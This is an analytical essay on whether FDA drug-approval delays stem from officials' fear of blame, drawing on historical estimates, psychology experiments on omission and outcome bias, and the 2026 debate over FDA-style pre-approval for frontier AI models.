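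Part of the lag had a simpler cause. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and several of its staff told Seidman that one official with the power to block them was responsible. He distrusted what drug companies told him and thought there were already enough drugs on the market. Fear of blame may have had little to do with his decisions, since he held these opinions sincerely, though his colleagues thought he took them to extremes.

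### Estimates of deaths from delay

The most famous estimate of deaths from regulatory delay also involves cardiovascular drugs. Beta blockers reduce the heart's workload by blocking the effects of adrenaline. In November 1981 the FDA approved the beta blocker timolol to prevent second heart attacks, seven months after a trial had shown that it reduced deaths. The FDA estimated that the drug could save 6,500 to 10,000 American lives a year. Gieringer multiplied this by seven months to get about 4,000 to 5,800 avoidable deaths. He also noted that some evidence for beta blockers had existed since 1974, and that a seven-year delay would have caused 45,000 to 70,000 avoidable deaths.

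The higher figure assumes that the early evidence justified approval and that doctors would have prescribed the drug to everyone who could benefit as soon as the FDA allowed it. Both assumptions are generous. American doctors already had another beta blocker, propranolol, and could legally have prescribed it after heart attacks without the FDA's approval for that use. Gieringer replies that doctors are usually reluctant to prescribe drugs for unapproved uses. Wardell had earlier estimated that the late arrival of a different beta blocker, alprenolol, caused more than 10,000 deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting call his estimate plausible but say that it lacked a rigorous statistical method and that they know of no attempt to replicate it.

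Beta blockers also show that earlier access is not always better. In 1973, Peltzman mentioned practolol as one of the drugs available in Britain but not in the United States. Some patients with asthma or heart failure could take it when they could not tolerate propranolol. Practolol later appeared in Gieringer's own table of drug disasters, with about 1,000 injury claims in Britain, 100 of them severe.

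Some of the harm from delay came from the older drugs people took while they waited for a new one. The sleeping drug nitrazepam reached the United States in 1971, five years after Britain. Wardell estimated that more than 3,700 Americans may have died from less safe sleeping drugs during those five years, according to Econlib. The estimate assumes that the people who died would have switched to nitrazepam.

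Gieringer also estimated the total number of deaths caused by delay. He asked medical experts how much of the fall in deaths from major diseases between 1950 and 1977 was due to new drugs, and concluded that the drugs had lowered the death rate by 50 to 102 per 100,000 people by 1977, or about 1.9 to 3.8 per 100,000 each year. If every improvement had come a year later, a country of 200 million would have had roughly 3,700 to 7,600 extra deaths a year, or 37,000 to 76,000 in a decade. Using approval times of 8 to 19 months, Gieringer estimated that delay caused 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade. He estimated that the FDA's strictness, compared with that of other countries, prevented only 5,000 to 10,000 casualties.

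His calculation shows how much harm delay could do, but it is weak evidence about what the 1962 law did. Most of the gains he counted came from drugs that the FDA had approved before 1962, when review was quick. Earlier approval does not guarantee earlier use. Drugs for high blood pressure produced much of the fall in deaths, yet doctors underused them for more than a decade after the first approvals, until a public education campaign took effect. His count of regulation's benefits leaves out harmful drugs that companies never developed or submitted because they expected the FDA to demand proper tests. Nobody can count those drugs, so the people whom regulation protected from them are as invisible as the people harmed by delay.

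### The right standard depends on the disease

These estimates are about whether the FDA is too strict overall, but the answer could differ from one disease to another. In the usual statistical test, regulators accept a 2.5% chance that a drug with no effect will pass by luck. With a stricter limit, they would approve fewer ineffective drugs but also reject more drugs that work, unless the company pays for a larger trial.

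Suppose companies test 100 useless drugs and 100 effective ones, and the regulator limits the chance of approving any given useless drug to 2.5%. If the trials are large enough to detect 80% of the effective drugs at that limit, the regulator would approve 80 effective drugs and two or three useless ones. If it raised the limit to 25%, it would approve 98 effective drugs and 25 useless ones, a gain of 18 effective drugs and about 22 useless ones. That is probably a good exchange for a cancer that kills nearly everyone who has it, but it would be a bad one for a mild condition with adequate treatments, because patients would suffer side effects and perhaps abandon a treatment that works.

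Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat made this calculation for 25 of the deadliest diseases in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019). They used Bayesian decision analysis, which weighs each mistake by its probability and the harm it would do. They based the harm of rejecting an effective drug on how much death and disability the disease causes in the United States, and the harm of approving an ineffective one on its side effects. For pancreatic cancer, the best limit on the chance of approving an ineffective drug was 24% to 28%, about ten times the standard 2.5%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was 1.2% to 1.5%, so the standard limit was too lenient.

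The exact figures depend on how the three researchers valued side effects and how many candidate drugs they assumed work. The pattern is harder to dismiss, and it does not fit the theory that fear of blame makes officials too strict about everything. A statistical convention that ignores the severity of the disease would make the FDA too strict in some cases and too lenient in others, even if nobody there worried about blame. In practice, the agency does relax its requirements for some serious diseases, and patients with those diseases were largely responsible for that.

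### How delay became visible

Researchers were the first to draw attention to the lag. In 1979, a House subcommittee held hearings on slow approvals, and Wardell testified. Only five years earlier, Schmidt had said he could find no hearing into a failure to approve a drug. The FDA then created a faster track for important drugs. By the early 1980s, according to Gieringer, it had cut approval times for them by as much as 40%, to an average of 19 months. Oraflex, an arthritis treatment, was one of the first drugs to use the fast track. Its maker withdrew it in 1982 after it killed 11 Americans and many more people in Britain, and critics again called for stricter regulation.

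AIDS patients changed the politics of delay more thoroughly. On October 11, 1988, more than a thousand activists led by ACT UP surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland and demanded faster access to experimental treatments. Later that month the FDA announced rules that could let drugs for life-threatening diseases skip the third and largest phase of trials. The protest was not the only cause, since a White House task force on deregulation had asked for such rules that summer. But these patients knew their diagnosis, knew one another and followed the trials closely enough to name the drugs they wanted, so when one of them died waiting, friends could blame a particular delay. In 1992 the agency went further and began granting accelerated approval based on surrogate markers, which are laboratory or other early signs that a drug is likely to help.

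Congress dealt with ordinary delays the same year through the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which companies would pay about $300 million over five years for the FDA to hire 600 more reviewers. In return, Carpenter and Ting explain, the agency promised that by 1997 it would review 90% of standard drugs within 12 months and 90% of priority drugs within six. The FDA estimated that each extra month on the market was worth an average of $10 million to a drug's maker, so companies had good reason to pay.

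Review times fell by about half. The median for standard drugs dropped from 22 months in 1993 to about 12 in 2003, and for priority drugs from 14 months to six, according to FDA figures cited by Viscusi and Zeckhauser. They also cite the economist Mary Olson, who found that the share of new American drugs approved first in the United States rose from 28% before the user fees to 40% between 1992 and 1997, and to 50% after further changes in 1997. By 2012 Nicholas Downing and colleagues found no clear American lag on average.

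The law both added 600 reviewers and set deadlines, so the fall in review times doesn't prove that fear of blame had caused the delays. If reviewers had simply been overworked, the extra staff would have sped up approvals whatever anyone feared. The deadlines changed the incentives, because a missed deadline is a restriction error that companies and Congress can date and count. We can't tell from the fall in review times alone which change mattered more.

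The FDA's experience with generics, the cheaper copies of drugs whose patents have expired, suggests that more money was not enough to speed up approvals. Congress introduced user fees for generics in 2012, but by 2015 the median approval time had risen from 32 months to 42, and Mulligan reports that the number of approvals had not increased. He suggests that the 1992 law succeeded because it helped manufacturers, patients and the FDA together, whereas faster generic approvals take money from companies that already sell the drug. The customers who would gain are numerous but unorganized, and few could know that a second manufacturer was waiting for approval. The delay costs them a lot, since the FDA found that a drug's only generic sold for just 6% less than the brand, while generics sold for 48% less when there were two.

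Approvals of generic drugs later rose, from 1,286 in the two years before May 2017 to 1,754 in the next two, after a new commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, made competition a priority. A determined official can therefore notice the hidden harm of delay without a public protest. Congress also told the FDA in August 2017 to prioritize drugs with few competitors, so Gottlieb does not deserve all the credit.

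### What faster review cost

The economists Tomas Philipson and Ernst Berndt found no statistically significant change in the share of drugs later withdrawn after a 1992 law sped up review. The share stayed at 2% to 3%, as quoted in *Quotations*. They and their colleagues also estimated the most harm the law could have done by letting through dangerous drugs. They attributed every later withdrawal to the law and assumed that the withdrawn drugs had no benefit. Under those assumptions, the loss was about 56,000 years of life, less than their estimate of what patients gained from earlier access.

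Withdrawals are a crude measure of harm because a drug can injure many people and stay on the market. Viscusi and Zeckhauser report that Olson studied 381 drugs approved between 1990 and 2004 and found fewer adverse reactions among those that had spent longer in FDA review or had reached the United States long after another country. As with thalidomide, though on a smaller scale, a country that waits can learn from patients elsewhere. Other countries learn more from American patients as more drugs launch first in the United States.

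Deadlines may also have caused errors. In 2008 Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons or to need a severe warning. FDA staff replied that the data contained mistakes and that the pattern was not statistically significant in the agency's own records. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Difficult cases might cluster there anyway, because reviewers settle the easy ones sooner. Still, the result is what one would expect if officials hurried to avoid a visible failure, and it suggests that a new source of blame can distort decisions as much as the old one did.

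Critics of fast approval cite Vioxx most often. The FDA approved it in 1999 after a six-month priority review. The trial that led to its withdrawal in 2004 showed that it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. According to Carpenter and Ting, the FDA scientist David Graham suggested that it had caused between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths. That is comparable to Gieringer's figure for seven years without beta blockers, so approval errors can be as deadly as the worst delays cited by critics of slow approval. But a few more months reviewing the same application would not have produced the later trial. The FDA would have needed to require larger and longer studies before approval, or to act faster on warning signs afterwards.

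Accelerated approval has a similar weakness, because it depends on later trials to confirm that a drug works and on the agency to withdraw the drug if they don't. Patients who organized to get a drug approved can resist its withdrawal, whether or not it works. The FDA gave the cancer drug Avastin accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it delayed tumor growth. Later trials did not show that patients lived longer, and the agency revoked the approval in 2011 despite protests from women who believed the drug was keeping them alive. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, won accelerated approval in 2011. A larger trial published in 2019 found no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

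Slow review did not catch every risk either. Carpenter and Ting used government auditors' findings on 196 drugs approved between 1976 and 1985, when the lag was still large. Half of the drugs later needed serious label changes, such as warnings about newly discovered side effects. This supports Viscusi and Zeckhauser's argument that some risks emerge only in wide use, although a new warning does not mean that a drug does more harm than good.

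Carpenter and Ting used the length of these label changes to measure approval errors. As their model predicts, among drugs submitted after relatively short testing, those from large, experienced firms had more text added to their labels than those from less experienced firms, and the relationship reversed after long testing. The first result comes from only 18 drugs and disappeared when they used a looser definition of short testing. The second was more reliable, but the effect was small. These results modestly support the idea that the FDA's errors depend on what firms choose to submit as well as on the agency's caution.

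### Who notices that a drug is missing

The COVID-19 vaccines show how an agency behaves when almost everyone is waiting for the same product. Moderna made its first batch for human trials by February 7, 2020. In March, the drug industry's trade association called 12 to 18 months a best case, but the FDA authorized Moderna's vaccine on December 18.

Mulligan, a former chief economist of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimated what a further six months of delay would have cost. His simpler method assumes 500,000 COVID deaths a year and a vaccine that prevents 90% of them, so a six-month delay means 225,000 more deaths. He values each life at $2.1 million, a low figure because most victims were old or already ill, which gives a total of about $0.47 trillion. His second method adds the value of the work, schooling and other activity that people give up to avoid infection, which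 gives a range of $0.68 trillion to $2.05 trillion.

The six months in this calculation is an assumption, not a measure of how long the FDA held the vaccines back. The calculation also relies on a 90% success rate that nobody could have known before the trials. It therefore strongly supports running trials and factories as fast as possible, but not skipping the trials.

Mulligan's more original point is that while people waited for a vaccine, they turned to substitutes that no regulator required to be proven safe or effective, such as closing schools and skipping medical appointments. Tabarrok, writing on Marginal Revolution, calls this a rarely considered cost of delay. It is hard to say how much of it the FDA is responsible for, since school boards and patients made those choices themselves, but the point also applies to the sleeping pills Americans took before nitrazepam arrived.

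Pressure for faster reviews has continued. In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers that would cut its review of selected drugs from about a year to one or two months. Like the 1992 deadlines, the vouchers apply to the last stage of a drug's development, when a company has a finished application and can complain about delays. The earlier stages take much longer, and Carpenter and Ting report that the time spent on clinical trials did not fall after the 1992 law, even as reviews became faster.

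Visibility therefore depends on who can organize. AIDS patients could fight for drugs they knew about, and companies could fight for applications they had already paid for. Both made delay a problem for officials. But when trials are too expensive for any company to begin one, the patients whom a treatment might have helped can't point to a specific drug or deadline.

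## Experiments on blame for acting and for holding back

The history of drug regulation can't isolate the effect of blame, because laws, budgets and medical science were changing too. In an experiment, psychologists can keep the harm constant and vary only how it came about. They have studied three habits of judgment that could make an approval error hurt an official's career more than a restriction error. People may condemn harmful acts more than harmful inaction, judge decisions by how they turned out, and care more about victims they can identify. The evidence is strongest for judging decisions by their results and weakest for caring more about identifiable victims.

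### Harm from acting and harm from doing nothing

Omission bias is the tendency to treat harm caused by acting as worse than the same harm caused by doing nothing. In 1990 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron tested for it with an imaginary vaccine. They asked people to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. The vaccine would prevent the flu but would kill some of the children who received it. People were asked for the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate. A parent who only wanted the child to survive would accept any rate below 10 in 10,000. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) reports that most people gave answers well below 9 in 10,000. Those people would accept about 5 in 10,000 on average, and some would accept no risk.

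A limit of 5 amounts to counting a death from the vaccine twice as heavily as a death from the flu. In the earlier example of the AI regulator, counting the harm from a bad release twice as heavily would lower the highest acceptable risk for release from 20% to 11%. That is a substantial bias, but the official who feared blame in that example would release only models with a risk below 2.7%. The rest of that official's caution would need another source, such as the public's failure to notice restriction errors.

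Some of the reluctance to vaccinate may reflect a moral view rather than a mistake. Baron and Ritov report that it fell sharply when people learned that the vaccine would kill only children whom the flu would have killed anyway. People apparently objected to killing children who would otherwise have lived. Approving a drug may provoke the same objection, because its side effects can kill different people from those it saves. Missing information also increased reluctance. In Ritov and Baron's *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), people were more reluctant when some children belonged to a "risk group" for dying from the vaccine and no test could identify them, although the overall risk was the same.

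Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, argue that much of the apparent reluctance to vaccinate came from the way researchers asked these questions. They surveyed 103 students and 192 other adults about a vaccine whose risks balanced those of the disease, and a clear majority of both groups chose to vaccinate. People's choices depended more on the regret they expected to feel if things went wrong, and some expected to regret vaccinating while others expected to regret not vaccinating. An official might likewise guard against whichever error seems more likely to bring regret, and that may not be a mistaken approval.

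Omission bias seems to be related to real choices. Asch, Baron and colleagues (1994), in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, sent 200 surveys to subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Mothers who showed the bias were more likely to resist vaccination, although readers of such a magazine are not typical parents. *Nudging Immunity*, an article on vaccinating children by default, describes a study by DiBonaventura and Chapman in which adults who showed more omission bias in an imaginary case were less likely to take a free flu vaccine. The bias does not seem to make harm from a vaccine look worse than harm from a disease. Jiménez, Mesoudi and Tehrani (2020), in *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall*, asked 202 women to imagine that their child was ill, either from a vaccine or from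 the disease it prevents. They found no difference between the two cases in how severe the women thought the symptoms were or how well the women remembered them.

Officials who fear blame worry about how others will judge them, so experiments in which people judge somebody else are more relevant. In a story that Spranca, Minsk and Baron published in 1991, a tennis player, John, knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the club's salad dressing. In one version John recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing while the opponent orders it. Of 33 participants, ten thought that recommending it was worse, none thought that staying silent was worse, and 23 rated neither as worse.

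Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the experiment online with 313 Americans. Each person read only one version of the story, so nobody could compare the act with the omission. People still rated John as more immoral when he recommended the dressing. The two groups' average ratings differed by 0.45 times the typical spread of ratings within a group (an effect size, *d*, of 0.45), so the average person who read about the act was harsher than about two thirds of those who read about the omission. The effect size was 0.47 for a second story, about a witness who either lies to the police or tells them nothing.

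The pattern extends beyond these two stories. *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* (DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban, 2012) found that people judged omissions to be less wrong than acts for 11 of 12 offenses. For euthanasia, participants chose an average sentence of 15 months for an act and 10 months for an omission. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) combined 21 samples from 13 articles and found an average effect of 0.45. The true average is plausibly between 0.14 and 0.77. There were some signs that researchers had left weaker results unpublished, but the effect survived most corrections for this.

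Yeung and colleagues also found a larger omission bias in judgments of morality and blame than in people's own decisions. An official with little omission bias may therefore still have reason to fear omission bias in how the public assigns blame.

These figures may overstate the bias against a regulator. John and the witness wanted to cause harm, and Jamison and colleagues found that people considered the acts more intentional than the omissions. People probably condemned the acts more partly because they believed that a person who acts wants the harm more, and they are unlikely to believe that about an official who approves a medicine. Inaction can also be innocent. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* points out that people sometimes do nothing because they don't realize they have a choice or don't have time to make one, but neither excuse applies to an FDA official who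 sends back an application.

### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the judge knows everything the decision-maker knew. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate decisions in 15 medical cases from −3 (an inexcusable mistake) to 3 (a clearly correct decision). In one case, a physician chose to perform heart surgery that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but that killed 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the average rating by 0.70.

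Many of the students remembered their earlier answers and repeated them, which probably reduced the effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues avoided this problem in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) by giving each of 692 people only one version of the heart surgery case. They found effects of 0.77 to 1.1, roughly twice the average effect for omission bias. The effect was 0.64 even among people who said outcomes should not count.

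Judging an agency by outcomes is often sensible when outsiders don't know what it knew, because a disaster is some evidence that it ignored a warning. But participants in these experiments knew the odds and still blamed the decision-maker for bad luck. An official who had written down an honest risk estimate before approving a drug would therefore have some, but probably not full, protection at a later hearing.

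Outcome bias alone need not make officials cautious, because people also judge decisions more favorably when they happen to turn out well. If a physician ordered this operation for many patients, 92% of the operations would succeed, and the students' ratings would average about 0.78, almost as good as the rating for a success. Refusing becomes the safer choice only if failures matter much more to a career than successes do, or if people rarely judge refusals.

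Baron and Hershey also tested how people judge a missed opportunity. They described someone's choice in a monetary gamble and revealed what would have happened if that person had chosen differently. Participants thought less of the decision when the rejected option turned out well. People will therefore blame someone for missing a benefit if they find out about it, but they usually don't find out when the FDA refuses a drug. Wardell's comparisons with Britain damaged the agency because they showed Americans some of what they had missed.

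This makes outcome bias a better explanation than omission bias for most of the critics' examples, and it suggests a different remedy. If people neglect restriction errors mostly because they never see the results, foreign data or limited trials could make officials answer for both errors. Better information would change little if people didn't care about restriction errors.

### Victims with names

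Critics of the FDA also rely on the idea that one known victim moves people more than many unknown ones, which psychologists call the identified-victim effect. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) studied this effect in donations to charity in *Sympathy and callousness*. Students who read about a girl called Rokia gave an average of $2.83, while those who read about the plight of millions gave $1.16. People who had been taught about this inconsistency before being asked to donate gave less to the identified victim but no more to the statistical ones.

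If regulation worked the same way, publicity about the invisible graveyard might make people less upset about the victims of bad drugs, but it would not make them care more about patients who die because useful drugs are delayed. This would still reduce the blame asymmetry and shift an official's threshold, which depends on the ratio between the two kinds of blame. But it would do so by making the public more callous, which the critics presumably don't want.

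However, the basic effect has not replicated well. According to FORRT's atlas of replication studies, Maier and colleagues repeated the study in *Sympathy and callousness* and found no support for the effect. Identifying the victim explained none of the variation in their results, and the margin of error allowed for at most 0.3%. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the identified victim effect*, which repeated a different classic experiment with 2,003 people, also failed to find the effect.

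These failures weaken the claim that blame comes from sympathy for identifiable victims. They don't affect the simpler claim that people can't blame an official for a death they can't trace to that official, however much they care about statistical victims. Donations are also an indirect measure of blame, since someone may give to a sick child without wanting to punish anybody.

### From public blame to officials' choices

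The critics' conclusion is about defensive decisions, in which an official chooses the option that will be easiest to justify if something goes wrong, while believing that another would be better for the public. If Miller's account is accurate, his supervisor clearly made a defensive decision by refusing to sign the approval for human insulin despite finding the evidence compelling. An official who refuses to approve the same drug out of sincere doubt has not decided defensively, even if the refusal does as much harm.

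The experiments show that people, many of them students and online volunteers, judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions and judge decisions by their results. They do not show that blame makes career officials restrict too much. For that to happen, officials would have to expect this blame, believe that it could damage them, and care about it more than about pressure from companies and patients. Their decisions would also have to be stricter than a fair weighing of both errors would justify. Crout's remark about a future drug disaster and the FDA officials' fear of another thalidomide support the idea that officials expect blame. The experiments on vaccines, tennis players and surgeons did not test any of these conditions.

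Officials also differ from the people in most of these stories because they have a duty to act. *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions* (Haidt and Baron, 1996) reports three experiments that varied the relationship between the person who did harm and the victim. For example, the two might be friends, strangers, or a superior and a subordinate. People judged harmful acts worse than harmful omissions, but the difference was smaller when the relationship carried more responsibility. In those cases, participants seemed to pay more attention to the outcome. Yeung and colleagues found some further evidence that responsibility matters, though their results depended on the statistical model. Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar (2018) describe a related argument by Hamilton and Sanders that people hold authorities more responsible than those of lower status.

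The FDA has a duty to let good drugs through as well as to keep bad ones out. If the public believes officials have that duty, it may blame them almost as much for a restriction error it knows about as for an approval error. The AIDS protests are consistent with this, since activists blamed the agency even though it had only failed to act. For a regulator, then, whether an error was an act or an omission may matter less than whether people can see it.

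### When restricting is the act

Regulators have to act to approve a product only if it needs permission. Under today's drug law, a new drug stays off the market if officials do nothing, but before 1962 it could be sold if they did nothing for sixty days. Where developers can release an AI model without permission, regulators likewise have to act to block it, so omission bias should make them more afraid of a restriction error than of an approval error.

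Ritov and Baron reported evidence in 1992 that the distinction between acting and holding back matters. People often prefer to keep things as they are, but this usually requires no action, so most studies don't show whether people prefer the current situation or prefer not to act. Ritov and Baron described choices in which keeping the current situation required action and giving it up did not, and people favored giving it up. When both options required action, people had no preference for the current situation.

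Later experiments complicated this result. Schweitzer found that people prefer the current situation for its own sake, in addition to preferring to do nothing, and Baron and Ritov found the same in 1994. If a model can be released without permission, these two preferences conflict before release, because doing nothing lets the model come out, while the current situation is a world without it. After release, both favor leaving the model available, so restricting a model that people already use should be especially hard. This combination, along with the reluctance to admit mistakes that Viscusi and Zeckhauser describe, may help explain why regulators are slow to withdraw drugs such as Avandia.

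People's judgments about causes could also protect an official who fails to stop a harmful model. Jamison and colleagues found that people saw omissions as less closely connected to the harm than acts, though the effects were small (0.21 to 0.27). The official could point to the company that released the model and the person who misused it. An official who wrongly blocks a model has no such defense, and the company that made it knows what it has lost. Its customers may not know what they have lost, in which case part of the restriction error would stay hidden.

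If Haidt and Baron's results apply to regulators, an explicit duty to stop dangerous models would weaken that protection. Praise might also encourage officials to act. *Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences* cites earlier findings that people praise someone more for bringing about a good result by acting than by doing nothing. Frances Kelsey, for example, received a medal for keeping thalidomide out of the United States when doing nothing would have let it through. Injuries to children abroad proved her right, but an official who blocks a dangerous AI model before anyone has used it may have no comparable proof of what the decision prevented.

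## Whether the drug argument carries over to AI models

In 2026 Anthropic gave only selected technology companies access to a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it could find and exploit software flaws. On May 6 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order covering future models that might create similar risks. Companies would release them only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug," as Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported.

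Andrew Tutt proposed an "FDA for algorithms" in 2016. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license the most capable models. Markus Anderljung and colleagues suggested requiring a license to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps even to develop one. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) collects these and other proposals. Shibu's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, joined the call in October 2026. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026) that Hinton said convincing the FDA takes about a billion dollars' worth of work, and that AI should face at least that requirement. Critics of the FDA would cite that cost as a reason not to copy the agency.

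### The argument against an FDA for AI

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and Neil Chilson answered the early proposals in the Federalist Society's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023). They made little use of the history of drug regulation. They mainly argued that the United States has never had a single regulator for a general-purpose technology such as software. Judging AI in policing takes different knowledge from judging AI in music, and existing agencies already have much of this knowledge. They also expected large AI companies to help write the rules and use them against smaller rivals. Finally, companies update their systems weekly or even daily, so many official audits would be out of date before anyone finished them.

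*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (Chilson, 2026), written after Hassett's remark, argues mainly from the FDA's record. It repeats the familiar argument about blame and the "invisible graveyard," then adds two facts about AI. Models often last only 10 to 15 months, so a slow review would use up much of their useful life. The same model also serves hospitals, banks, laboratories and other users, so holding it back could slow the whole economy. Chilson concludes that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a treatment for a disease.

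Chilson also argues that requiring approval would violate the constitutional protection of speech, because AI models produce information. This legal objection would apply even if officials weighed both errors perfectly. Instead of approval, Chilson wants the government to support voluntary testing, shared standards and a rapid response to specific threats.

Hassett's proposal was narrower than the one Chilson attacks. Hassett was talking about models that "potentially create vulnerabilities," and MeriTalk's *White House Weighs Safety Reviews for Frontier AI Models* reported that the order would probably apply to Mythos first. A rule for a few models with a known dangerous ability would delay far fewer products than a rule for AI in general.

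### Who would notice a delayed model

Some supporters of approval regulation accept the first step of the argument. In *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, Emilia Javorsky concedes that drug regulators have no incentive to take risks and want to avoid the political fallout from a bad approval. In a 2024 draft on approval regulation for AI, Carpenter, who modeled the FDA as an agency that learns before it acts, wrote that the libertarian critics "may have it right," though he thought people first needed to work out what an approval regime would involve.

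But blame may be less one-sided for AI, because a delayed model is much easier to notice than a delayed drug. The company knows what it has built, and its customers can compare the old version with what competitors offer. Koonin argues in *Regulating AI Development* (2026) that the group of people who benefit from AI, including doctors, farmers and software developers, is "too broad and too vocal" for any administration to restrain AI development for long.

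The reaction to Hassett supports this. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, soon distanced the administration from the idea, and CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes resistance from the technology industry and others in the White House. *Trump killed his own AI order* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that President Trump postponed an order on AI oversight in May because he feared it would reduce America's advantage, then signed another on June 2. Koonin notes that the June order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. The prospect of restriction errors was visible enough to stop a licensing scheme before it began.

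However, those were decisions by politicians about whether to have a scheme at all. Presidents can take credit for a growing industry, while an official who signs approvals at an agency would mostly risk being blamed for letting a dangerous model through. The politics could also change after an accident. Congress gave the FDA power to review new drugs in 1938, a year after a toxic medicine killed more than 100 people.

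Some losses would stay hidden even if everyone knew about the delay. For example, a patient has no way of finding out that their doctor would have caught a disease earlier with a better model.

### Products that last about a year

Chilson contrasts the 10 to 15 months that a model lasts with the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug. The article gives no source for the first figure. The second covers everything from discovery to approval, including years of laboratory work and trials. The FDA's review of a standard drug takes about a year. The fair comparison is between that review and whatever time a regulator would add after a model was otherwise ready.

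A year-long review would still make no sense for a product that its maker replaces after a year, but a month-long review would be tolerable. If companies release a new model every twelve months and each one arrives 30 days late, every model still gets a full year of use, starting a month later than it could have. Users would spend about one month of each year on an older model while a newer one was under review.

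Fast replacement also limits the damage from a restriction error. If a regulator wrongly blocks a model, a better one will probably be ready within about a year, and the regulator may allow that one. Patients may wait much longer to get a substitute for a wrongly blocked drug.

The frequent updates that Thierer and Chilson describe are a more serious problem. Requiring approval for every update would cause repeated delays, including to fixes for safety flaws, while requiring it for none would let a company gradually turn an approved model into a different product. The regulator would therefore need a rule for which changes are large enough to review, and nobody has a reliable one.

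### What a month's delay costs

The cost of a delay depends on what people can use in the meantime. It equals the extra daily value each user would get from the new model over the best available alternative, multiplied by the number of users and the days of delay. If a new model would be worth an extra $0.50 a day to each of 10 million users, a 30-day delay would cost them $150 million.

If a rival offers nearly the same ability, the advantage might be only $0.05 per user per day, and the loss falls to $15 million. The delayed company may lose far more than that, but much of its loss is revenue that the rival gains. If the regulator instead holds back every comparable model, users must stay with the previous generation. With the advantage back at $0.50 and 100 million users, the same month's delay costs $1.5 billion.

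For comparison, the FDA's estimate for the beta blocker timolol implies about 530 to 820 deaths per 30 days of delay. At the low value per life that Mulligan used for COVID victims, that is a loss of $1.1 billion to $1.7 billion. Chilson's claim is therefore plausible for a very popular model that is much better than any available alternative, but probably wrong for one that rivals can nearly match.

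Foreign models make the effects of review harder to judge. Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, argues that review would slow American progress and fail to stop criminals, who could download models released abroad. These claims partly undercut each other. If a foreign model is just as good, ordinary people can use it too, so the delay does them little harm. Both claims can be true only if law-abiding users avoid foreign models and criminals do not. Hospitals and banks may well avoid them because they have secrets to protect.

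Slower medical research could add a lot to the cost. Suppose the model would have made the search for a new drug 20% faster, and that the drug will save 5,000 lives a year. In 30 days without the model, researchers do work that would have taken 25 days with it, so they finish the search five days later. If the drug then reaches patients five days later, about 68 more people die. At Mulligan's figure, this is a loss of $144 million, almost as much as the loss to all 10 million users in the first example. Most searches fail, which reduces the expected loss from each one, but a popular model might help with hundreds of them. These deaths would be as hard to see as any in the invisible graveyard, because they would happen years later among people who never knew that a model had been late.

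This effect is limited. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) points out that AI speeds up finding a promising molecule far more than proving that the drug works in patients. Delaying a model therefore does little harm to patients waiting for drugs already in trials. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* argues that better candidates would not make trials a formality either, since researchers also use trials to learn about the disease.

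A model's use in every sector raises the stakes, but does not by itself justify a more lenient standard. In the earlier formula, a harm of 100 and a benefit of 25 gave a fair threshold of 20%. If general usefulness multiplies both figures by ten, the threshold is 250/1,250, which is still 20%. Chilson needs to show that breadth adds more to the benefits than to the harms. The article lists many benefits, such as reading medical scans and detecting fraud, but mentions only in passing that some uses are dangerous.

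A model's breadth does make partial restrictions possible. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, argues that the danger usually lies in particular abilities and who can use them, so rules should target those and leave the rest of the model alone. A company can refuse requests to attack computer networks and still let everyone translate documents. It can also give network defenders access first, which Chilson considers reasonable. If these restrictions work, they keep some of the benefit that a complete ban would lose.

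### Testing a drug and testing a model

Carpenter and Ezell examine what allows approval regulation to work for drugs, and find that frontier models do not yet meet the conditions.

| Condition | New drugs | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| A definable product | Each patient takes the same molecule | Developers and users can retrain a model or connect it to new tools |
| Known harms with measurable probabilities | Researchers know to look for liver damage, for example, and can count the cases | Some feared harms have never happened, and there may be others that nobody has imagined |
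| Observable testing | Companies must register a drug before testing it on people | Developers can test in private and keep incomplete records |
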